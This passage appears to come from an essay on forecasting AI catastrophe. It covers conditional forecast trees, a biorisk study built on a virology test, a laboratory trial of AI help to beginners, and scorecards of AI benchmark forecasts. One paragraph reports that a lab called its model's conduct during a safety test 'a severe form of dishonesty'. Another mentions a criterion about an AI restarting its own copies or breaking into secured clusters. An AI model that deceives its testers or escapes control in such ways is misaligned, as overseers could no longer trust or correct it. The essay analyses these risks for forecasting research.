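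For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks participants would treat such a change mainly as a sign that new evidence had appeared. If so, they could infer that something important had happened, but they wouldn't know in advance what to look for.

### Why one question could hardly close the gap

Arithmetic limits how much any early question can be expected to narrow a disagreement, so the 5% figure may not reflect a failure to find good questions. If two people agree on how likely an early event is, the average gap between their estimates after it resolves can't be smaller than the gap today, because each person's estimates on the two branches, weighted by probability, must average to their present estimate. The answer can be expected to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely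 the event is.

In this invented example, a worried person starts at 25% and a sceptic at 1%, a gap of 24 points.

| | Chance of the early event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, same view of the event | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| Sceptic, same view of the event | 20% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Worried, different view of the event | 60% | 35% | 10% |
| Sceptic, different view of the event | 10% | 6.4% | 0.4% |

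If both forecasters give the event a 20% chance, the gap between them widens to 42 points if it happens and narrows to 19.5 if it doesn't, for an average of 24, the same as the original gap. If one gives it 60% and the other 10%, the gap becomes 28.6 points if it happens and 9.6 if it doesn't. The average is then about 15, using a compromise probability of 29% for the event.

To help settle the dispute, a question should therefore be one on which the sides make different short-term forecasts. The tournament had already shown that people with opposite views on extinction mostly agree about the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly says of its disappointing result that if a single question could settle much of the disagreement, the participants would probably disagree less already.

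### Checking whether forecasters keep their promises

A conditional forecast contains two claims that need separate checks. Someone who says "C has a 20% chance by 2030, and if it happens I'll put extinction by 2100 at 10%" will get a Brier score for the first number in 2030, but no score for the second until 2100, if ever.

But by giving the 10%, the forecaster also promises to update, and whether they do can be checked much earlier. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants for new estimates once the 2030 questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data set lists participants' conditional forecasts under aliases, so nobody would have to rely on a forecaster's memory of what they once said would persuade them.

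A forecaster who doesn't update as promised may have resisted unwelcome evidence, never thought hard about the original number, or learned something else in the meantime. There will be plenty of other AI news between 2023 and 2030, and a forecaster who sees a warning sign and then a breakthrough in safety can reasonably leave their forecast unchanged.

Comparing forecasters would remove some of this ambiguity, because they are all exposed to the same news. If C happens, people whose conditional forecasts implied large increases should raise their estimates more than those whose forecasts implied small ones. If there is no difference, the conditional forecasts were poor guides even to the forecasters' own later opinions. It would also help to collect the new estimates before showing people their earlier answers, since they could otherwise just copy them.

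This test measures how well forecasters predict their own updates, not whether their forecasts are accurate. A forecaster might move from 3% to 10%, exactly as they said they would, when the right answer was 0.1% or 50%. Still, a value-of-information score assumes that people will update as they say, so if many forecasters didn't, the ranking of questions would be less reliable.

### Conditions that never happen

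Most of the events in the table are unlikely, and if an event doesn't happen, nobody can check the promise attached to it. A forecaster can therefore give an extreme number for an unlikely event with little risk of embarrassment. The superforecaster who promised a hundredfold increase gave the event a 0.5% chance, so by that estimate there was a 99.5% chance that the promise would never be tested.

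If AI has not shut large numbers of people out of essentials by 2030, the same forecaster's numbers imply that their extinction estimate should halve, from 0.1% to 0.05%. In the worked example, a forecaster who starts at 3% should drop to 1.25% if C doesn't happen, which is the more likely outcome. Someone who said a warning sign would alarm them should be somewhat reassured when it doesn't appear. The survey asked only about the branch where the warning sign appears, and many respondents may not have noticed what their answers implied about the other branch.

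Researchers can also choose events with a chance closer to 50%, so that both branches are realistic. The interviewers' minimum was 10%, and they later wondered whether it should have been higher. Researchers could also practise on subjects where every question resolves quickly. The institute has tried conditional trees on baseball games, and simulated worlds would let researchers see both branches. But skill at these subjects might not carry over to forecasting extinction.

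Opening the questions to the public doesn't solve the problem. In August 2024 the institute posted the ultimate question on a forecasting website, along with four early questions and a pair of conditional questions for each (Metaculus, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). One question in each pair assumes the early event happens, and the other assumes it doesn't. Once the early question resolves, one of the pair no longer applies and the other remains open until 2100.

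### A warning sign can raise the forecast while lowering the risk

The experts' estimates of the probability of extinction would almost double if AI shut many people out of essentials by 2030. Will Aldred, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, found this surprising. Such an event would suggest that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments and companies into acting, which could make extinction less likely overall.

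Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is hard to control and an 80% chance that it is easy to control, and that AI never causes extinction if it is easy to control.

| | AI is hard to control | AI is easy to control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of a warning event | 50% | 10% |
| Extinction after a warning | 20% | 0% |
| Extinction without a warning | 30% | 0% |

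If AI is hard to control, a warning cuts the risk by a third because people react to it. But a warning is five times as likely if AI is hard to control as it is otherwise. The overall probability of extinction is therefore 11% after a warning and 3.7% without one. A forecaster should become more worried on seeing the warning, even though people's reaction to it lowers the risk.

McCaslin and colleagues' trees include any event that would change a forecaster's mind, whether it affects the risk or is only a sign of it. This works for monitoring the risk, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the tree to choose a policy. For example, forecasters might give extinction a higher probability if governments ban large training runs, because they expect governments to do so only after something alarming. It would be a mistake to treat that forecast as evidence against a ban.

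Estimating a policy's effect requires a different question. Forecasters could estimate the risk assuming that a government decided on the ban by coin toss, so the decision would reveal nothing about how dangerous AI was. They could also give separate estimates for the cases where AI is hard and easy to control, as in the table. No one can score either kind of estimate.

Aldred also raised the possibility that the most dangerous systems would be good at avoiding warning signs. If so, an uneventful decade should reassure forecasters less than a simple tree suggests.

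### Has any of the questions resolved?

The question about deceptive AI appears to have been answered already. It could resolve as yes by 2030 in three ways, and the easiest required only that a leading lab publicly report deceptive behaviour, or something equivalent, by one of its state-of-the-art systems. Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its October 2026 assessment of the July attack during the UK AI Security Institute's test.

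On average, the experts had given a yes a 66% chance and the superforecasters 32%, so a yes favours the experts by about 2 to 1. It is weaker evidence about extinction. The experts' answers implied that a yes would raise their extinction estimates by only about a tenth. The superforecasters' answers implied that it would roughly triple theirs on average, so the institute could now ask the same eight people whether their estimates have risen that much.

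They might reasonably object that this was not the event they had in mind. The other two ways to resolve the question required an official investigation or at least $10,000 of damage, and McCaslin and colleagues summarize the question as being about "a costly incident". According to the UK AI Security Institute, the July test did no harm. Similar disputes could affect other questions. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration asked whether one criterion meant that an AI could restart its own copies or break into secured computing clusters, which would be far harder.

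Some of the remaining questions will take effort or time to resolve. Someone has to assemble a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists to resolve the pathogen question, and the revenue question can't be answered yes until every two-year period up to 2030 has passed.

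## The 2025 biological risk study: an indicator reached sooner than expected

Most of the early questions in the conditional trees resolve in 2030 or later. In a study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute happened to ask about an early event that occurred within months of the participants' forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) summarizes the answers of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate, and 59% claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants first estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which language models had reached some level of ability by early 2026. In one scenario, AI matched the best of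 five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

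The superforecasters' answers were similar. The safeguards included protection against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), a rule that the most capable models stay proprietary, and a requirement that companies that make DNA screen their customers and orders. Participants considered these safeguards only in scenarios where AI was already helping non-experts to make a virus, so the 0.4% is not an estimate of the risk after a high test score.

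### A threshold expected after 2030

Most participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The institute thinks models have probably also passed another of its thresholds, on long written questions about biological threats.

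This looks like the same mistake the tournament participants made about AI benchmarks, but part of it was about what models could already do. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. A model released in February 2024 had already beaten the median virologist, and one from October 2024 ranked in the 75th percentile. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and TIME reports that participants did not know SecureBio was running these tests, so they had to guess current capabilities as well as the speed of progress. Beating the best team is harder than beating a typical virologist, but anyone who had seen those scores would probably have chosen an earlier date.

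The mistake about timing also affected the overall estimate of 0.3%. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI reaches the threshold by early 2026, can't consistently think there is more than a 20% chance of reaching it by then, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Medians of a group need not obey this rule exactly, but the low overall estimate evidently depended on expecting slow progress. On the experts' own numbers, it was out of date by the time the institute published it.

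### Did the experts become more worried?

TIME reported in July 2025 that human-caused pandemics could be five times as likely as a year earlier. The figure came from combining the experts' conditional forecast with the o3 result. Nobody had yet asked the experts whether their estimates had risen to 1.5%.

The institute told TIME it planned to survey the same people again, which would show whether they had updated as promised. It doesn't appear to have published the results yet.

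A later survey by the institute provides a hint. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They began this work after August 2025, when the o3 result had been public for months. Their question about 2028 was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, the same as the first group gave before the o3 result came out.

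If the second group had known about o3 and agreed with the first group's conditional forecast, its median should have been about 1.5%. The groups were separate samples, so the comparison can't show that anyone failed to revise their forecast as they had said they would. Some people in the second group may not have heard about the result, and others may never have thought the test mattered much. The first group may also have exaggerated its conditional forecasts, since being asked about 13 dramatic scenarios in a row could suggest to respondents that their answers should change.

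Even the planned survey of the original experts could be hard to interpret, because an expert who still says 0.4% might believe that AI companies have since introduced good safeguards. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt the safeguards of mid-2025, since 89.6% of participants in its trial reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from the models.

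### When one measurement can stand in for another

Even if every expert had raised their forecast to 1.5%, this would not show that a high score on the virology test makes an epidemic five times as likely. Waiting for epidemics won't settle the question either. If no epidemic occurred in 2028, the evidence would favour 0.3% over 1.5% by only 1.01 to 1, and rejecting a constant yearly risk of 1.5% would take about 200 years without an epidemic.

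Medical researchers have a similar problem when the outcome they care about is slow to appear. To find out sooner whether a drug prevents strokes, they may measure its effect on blood pressure. Blood pressure is then a surrogate outcome, a quick measurement used in place of the outcome that matters to patients.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for a valid surrogate. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. S has to predict T, and once S is known, Z must add nothing:

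P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

For blood pressure, this means two patients with the same reading have the same risk of a stroke, whether or not they reached that reading by taking the drug. The drug then affects strokes only through blood pressure. Few surrogates meet this standard exactly, so researchers look for many trials that measured both outcomes and check whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the true outcome most.

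A surrogate can predict the outcome very well in untreated patients and still fail when a treatment changes the surrogate. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. Of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The extra beats were partly a sign of a damaged heart, which the drugs did not repair, and the drugs could also cause fatal heart rhythms.

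The virology test could mislead for a related reason. Here the treatment is access to AI, and the first true outcome to consider is success in the laboratory. People who can work out how to fix a virology experiment without AI have usually spent years doing such experiments, which gave them both the knowledge and the manual skill. A beginner who copies the same answers from o3 gets the same score without either. Two people with the same score can therefore have very different chances of success depending on how they got it, which Prentice's equation rules out.

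The experts' estimates suggest that some of them may have given the score too much weight. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.5% if AI did well on the test, but 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. If a high score mattered only because it might mean that AI could help non-experts that much, it should not raise the estimate more than the help itself would. The difference is small and may be noise. The experts may also have been thinking about other viruses, or about the help AI could give to trained virologists.

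Nuclear engineers could trace how a near miss might lead to a meltdown, but there is no agreed account of how an AI model's test score might translate into an epidemic. Such an account would also have to cover how many people want to cause one. Researchers can test the first steps by checking whether an AI model that does well on questions helps a beginner answer them, and whether it then helps the beginner in a laboratory.

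### Beginners at a screen and in a laboratory

AI made beginners much more accurate on computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave difficult problems from eight sets to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology, allowing up to 13 hours for some problems. Participants with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

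The models working alone often did better than beginners using them, so the beginners were not making full use of the models' ability even before any laboratory work. An indicator based on a model's score alone can therefore overstate what beginners can do with its help.

Laboratory trials were tiny until 2025. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants, which found no evidence that AI helped, and one with ten, which found a trend in favour of AI but was too small to be conclusive.

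*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such study so far, a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models' safety filters were off, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

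The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The large advantage seen on computer tasks did not appear on this measure.

So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so this result doesn't show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues monitored 22 steps, and people with AI got further at 21 of them. The researchers also pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The trial makes a fourfold improvement in the laboratory unlikely, but is compatible with anything from slight harm to a bit more than a doubling.

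Forecasts depend on why the result was weak. If beginners failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, better models might change little. Some evidence supports that explanation, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the models were also frequently wrong, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the participants' conversations for SecureBio and the research organization RAND. It also found that models from 2026 were more accurate. A model could evidently beat virologists on carefully written questions and still mislead a beginner.

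The link between test scores and laboratory success may therefore get stronger as models improve. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites work showing that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. Researchers would need another trial to learn how many beginners could follow such guidance. A surrogate that failed with 2025 models could become informative with later ones, so researchers would have to keep checking it.

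Success in the trial is only a surrogate for the ability to make a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial also included only beginners. Trained biologists are better at spotting wrong answers and asking useful follow-up questions, so AI could make them more dangerous without helping beginners much.

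### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 respondents to predict the result of the Active Site trial before they saw it. The table shows the median predictions for the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
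| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median respondent expected about 21 of the 77 people with AI to succeed, and four did. Forecasters had expected too little of AI on the virology test, but they expected too much practical help from it in this trial. Correcting for past errors by expecting more from AI on every question would therefore be a mistake.

Superforecasters came closest, but with only 17 virologists, the differences between groups could be due to chance. The virologists erred most in forecasting how well beginners would do without AI. The forecasts of the success rates were clearly wrong, but the forecast of AI's effect may not have been. The virologists' two medians imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, close to what Hong and colleagues estimated from the pooled data. The medians for all respondents imply a factor of 2.25, which the trial doesn't rule out.

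The respondents who best predicted the trial did not view the danger very differently from the group as a whole. The most accurate fifth had put the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, while the whole group had put it at 0.3%. That gap is small compared with the disagreement among all respondents, since the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

Three months later, 65 of the respondents learned the results and gave new estimates. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most had expected more beginners to succeed, so a modest fall makes sense. It also shows that at least some of them treated laboratory success as relevant to the risk.

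Respondents also estimated outbreak risk under hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Their median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of people with AI and 5% without it succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. Even the higher estimate was below the 1.5% that the first study's experts had given for a high test score alone.

The median forecast for a repeat of the study was that 7% of people with AI would succeed in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%. Respondents agreed very closely, though most had not yet seen the models, perhaps because they had all just learned the 2025 result and each other's predictions. A repeat would take about eight weeks in a laboratory. If a quarter of the people with AI succeeded, that would refute those forecasts and make it possible to check whether the same respondents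 really moved to 0.7%.

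## Scorecards for AI progress forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The laboratory trial gave forecasters one quick result to learn from. Questions about AI benchmarks and company revenue resolve far more often, and since 2025 several groups have compared forecasts on these questions with the outcomes. These scorecards are the closest AI forecasting has to the ongoing verification of rain forecasts, although most are one-off reviews and some forecasters graded their own work.

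### A monthly panel

The most regular effort is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute launched it publicly in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, and plans to survey them about once a month for three years. The project's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), says the surveys also track superforecasters and the general public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on science and medicine, reports answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists, 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

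Panelists often forecast the same quantity for several dates, such as the ends of 2026, 2030 and 2040. Once the early dates pass, the institute can see who was accurate and what those people forecast for the later dates. It tried this with the 2022 tournament, but LEAP has far more questions about AI.

Few of these questions have reached their deadlines. Benjamin Todd, a panelist who writes about AI, reviews several of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Most panelists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

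On other questions, AI passed the forecast long before the deadline. In the fourth wave, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. A model able to solve between about 12% and 62% of such problems could plausibly get that result, so the exact score means little. Even so, the forecast for 2026 was clearly too low.

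The panel has also had trouble with definitions. One first-wave question asked panelists to predict the panel's own later judgement of how fast AI had progressed. Critics found an error in how the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented the answers, and the institute revised the post and the report.

### The three-hour mark

The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about METR's time horizon. METR gives AI models software tasks and estimates how long skilled people need for the same tasks. Models succeed more often on tasks that people finish quickly, so METR fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 80% time horizon is the human task time at which that chance is 80%. A model with a three-hour 80% horizon should complete about four in five tasks that take a skilled person three hours, however long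 the model takes.

The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey wave opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median and nearly reached the other two, more than seven months before the end of the forecast period.

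These forecasts were close to a simple trend. METR's original report in 2025 found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. There were 8.4 months between the start of the survey and the end of the year, so the trend gives

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours,

which is the experts' median. If horizons doubled every four months, which is closer to the pace since 2024, the answer would be 6.4 hours. Todd had predicted 6 hours for the end of the year and considered that forecast on track in October.

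For later dates, the experts expected slower progress than even the seven-month trend implies. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028, but a horizon that doubles every seven months from 1.5 hours would reach eight hours in September 2027. If the trend holds, the panel will know within a year or so that both medians were too late.

### Grading a scenario

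In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, group members Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compare the scenario's many numbers for 2025 with events. They express each result as a multiplier of the predicted pace, where 1 means that a quantity moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

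| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |

(SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems, mostly bugs to fix.)

OpenAI's valuation roughly illustrates how a multiplier works. The company was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario predicted a rise to $500 billion in about two months, but the rise took about six, so the actual pace was about a third of the predicted one.

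In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated overall progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate was about 75%. They also used these estimates to adjust the scenario's dates. The start of 2027 was 21 months after the scenario's publication, and 21/0.65 is about 32 months, so the events of early 2027 would begin in December 2027. At 75%, those events would begin in August 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect somewhat later dates than these because they think growth in computing power and research staff will slow.

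The 65% also depends on how they combined the predictions. They averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They consider the category figures a better guide, but the individual figures make the scenario look considerably more accurate.

For time horizons, there was even some doubt about what the forecast had been, because the group's original graph contained an error. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace on that graph but 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model behind it. A forecaster who can choose between two versions afterwards has too much freedom, even if the correction is honest, as it seems to be here. The speed-up that AI gives to software research, which can't be measured directly, came out behind schedule mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up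 in early 2025.

Todd puts the pace of progress at 70 to 90% of that in *AI 2027*, which makes the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. But this pace multiplier does not measure calibration. *AI 2027* gave one course of events, which Todd notes was the outcome its writers thought most likely and came earlier than their median. They could have published the same scenario while thinking slower progress was more likely than not.

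### 421 forecasters and one year

The AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, surveyed 421 people on their forecasts for the end of 2025. It recruited them mostly through X and its own newsletter. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The starting values in the table include scores from OpenAI's o3 model that some respondents did not know about when they answered.

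| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
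| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Forecasters overestimated SWE-bench scores, partly because they expected companies to train models specifically for the benchmark. They underestimated Cybench scores by 20 percentage points. Several had thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

The worst underestimate was revenue, which was almost twice the forecast. This was partly because the starting figure was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A better figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from that higher base, but it grew 4.8-fold.

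Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The revenue figure fell inside only 58% of the ranges, while the SWE-bench score fell inside 87%. The average over the seven questions was about 77%, close to the intended 80%. Seven outcomes are too few to show good calibration, but they don't suggest gross overconfidence.

### Which forecasters were too slow?

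Todd compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to such a problem in September 2026. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by December 2027, which gives a Brier score of 0.86. Todd had also predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but models reached 94% by September.

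The ranking of the groups is less certain than the general finding. Company leaders mostly made public remarks, whereas panelists answered formal questions, so the two groups were not tested in the same way. The superforecasters' disadvantage may also be disappearing, since they forecast slightly faster progress than the experts on both time-horizon questions in 2026.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline makes forecasters look too cautious. A forecast of the best score by the end of 2026 can be shown to be too low as soon as a model beats it, but it can't be shown to be too high until the year is over. Some overestimates therefore couldn't be identified in October, possibly including Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

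A scorecard's results also depend on which forecasts it includes, and forecasts that make the news are likely to be extreme. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers the "loudest public predictions", and five of its 11 forecasts had resolved by September. The prediction of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The other four predicted more progress than occurred, including predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

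### Which baseline would have won?

In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was closer to the result than a forecast of no change on six of the seven questions. The exception was public concern, which rose only slightly when forecasters had expected it to rise fivefold. The tournament participants did worse against the same baseline, but the survey mostly asked about things that were changing fast.

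A forecast that extended the right trend would have been much harder to beat. Todd explains that progress sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster rate would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. The new rate continued, so extending the last year or so of data would have produced better forecasts.

However, someone who chooses that baseline in 2026 already knows the outcome. A fair test needs a rule fixed in advance, such as "use the last 12 months of data", and a backtest of that rule over many earlier periods. The rule that performed best in 2025 would do badly in a year when progress returned to its older, slower rate.

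A forecast also depends on the scale used to extend the trend. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. If so, adding two points a year to a score of 10% would be far too cautious. The doublings have to stop near the top of a benchmark, and the forecasts for SWE-bench were too high partly because people expected scores to rise quickly almost to the limit.

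### One error or many?

The benchmark misses may all come from one mistake. Anyone who expected AI progress to slow to its earlier rate would have forecast too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons, so adding more benchmarks would only count the same mistake again.

If n errors all have a correlation of ρ with each other, they reveal about as much about a forecaster's average bias as

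n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. Ten errors with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.4. If forecasters had no bias and the questions were independent, ten misses in the same direction would happen by chance only once in 512 times. With the equivalent of one or two independent questions, it would be unremarkable.

This objection is strong for any single year, but forecasters underestimated benchmark results in Steinhardt's contest from 2021, in the 2022 tournament and again in LEAP in late 2025. Each time, they could have learned from the previous results. Three misses in the same direction would happen by luck a quarter of the time, so this is modest evidence that forecasters habitually underestimate benchmark results. The AI Digest's forecasters, who followed AI closely, did not clearly have this habit. Five of the seven results in their survey were higher than the median forecast,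 but two of those five forecasts were almost exactly right.

A shared mistake can still matter a great deal, because if many forecasts depend on how fast AI improves, getting that speed wrong makes them all wrong. The objection limits how confidently anyone can predict the next error from past ones.

### Should past bias be used to correct new forecasts?

Weather forecasters corrected themselves in this way in 1965, when the regional office told stations that their 70% and 80% forecasts were too high. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, now adjusts its experts' forecasts for pessimism. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows the experts' median forecast and an adjusted one for six events, next to forecasts from the website Metaculus and several AI systems. Publishing both is good practice because readers can later check whether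 the adjustment helped.

A correction is most reasonable when the same kind of expert answers similar questions repeatedly, as in Bright Line Watch, which was on its 29th survey wave.

The largest study of forecasting bias had an unexpected result for AI. Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues, most of whom work in psychology at Tel Aviv University, published it in *PNAS* in October 2026. Their preprint, *The knowability of the future*, describes the method. They analyzed about a million resolved forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering 12 subjects and periods from hours to years, and found them well calibrated overall.

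NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that the platforms systematically overestimated the chance of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chance of events involving elections. It also reports that forecasts were already calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Later forecasts improved mainly by better separating events that would happen from those that would not, as rain forecasts do when the day gets closer.

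In *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, Decker (2026) argues that even perfectly calibrated forecasts can be useless, and so compares Brier scores. The comparison found that prediction markets consistently beat the available alternatives except sports-betting odds.

A million forecasts also amount to far fewer than a million independent tests. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) explains that one event on Kalshi or Polymarket can have several contracts. For example, an election can have a contract for each candidate, and the result settles them all.

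Forecasters underestimated AI benchmark scores, but the platforms' users overestimated the likelihood of technology events. These findings can both be true, because a question such as "will this company release this product by June?" can resolve as no in many ways, while a benchmark score rises whenever any company succeeds. Someone who wants to correct a forecast of AI extinction has to decide whether it is more like the product question or the benchmark score.

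Suppose, purely for illustration, that each bias justified changing the odds by a factor of two. Applied to the two sides of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the corrections would give:

| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Odds doubled, as if it were like a benchmark | 0.24% | 33% |
| Odds halved, as if it were like a technology event | 0.06% | 11% |

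Neither correction narrows the disagreement much. The two groups' odds differ by a factor of about 200 both before and after, because each correction treats the groups alike. Correcting only one group would require evidence that it had been more biased on similar questions, and no sufficiently similar questions have resolved.

A correction can also come too late. Todd had noticed the problem with trends by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts afterwards, so raising those forecasts to allow for the earlier errors would have corrected for the same problem twice. Raising every forecast about AI would also make some less accurate, such as those of the respondents who expected too much of beginners in the laboratory trial.

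Moving a cautious forecast of next year's benchmark scores towards the recent trend is sensible, but the evidence doesn't support a similar adjustment to extinction forecasts.

### From capability to harm

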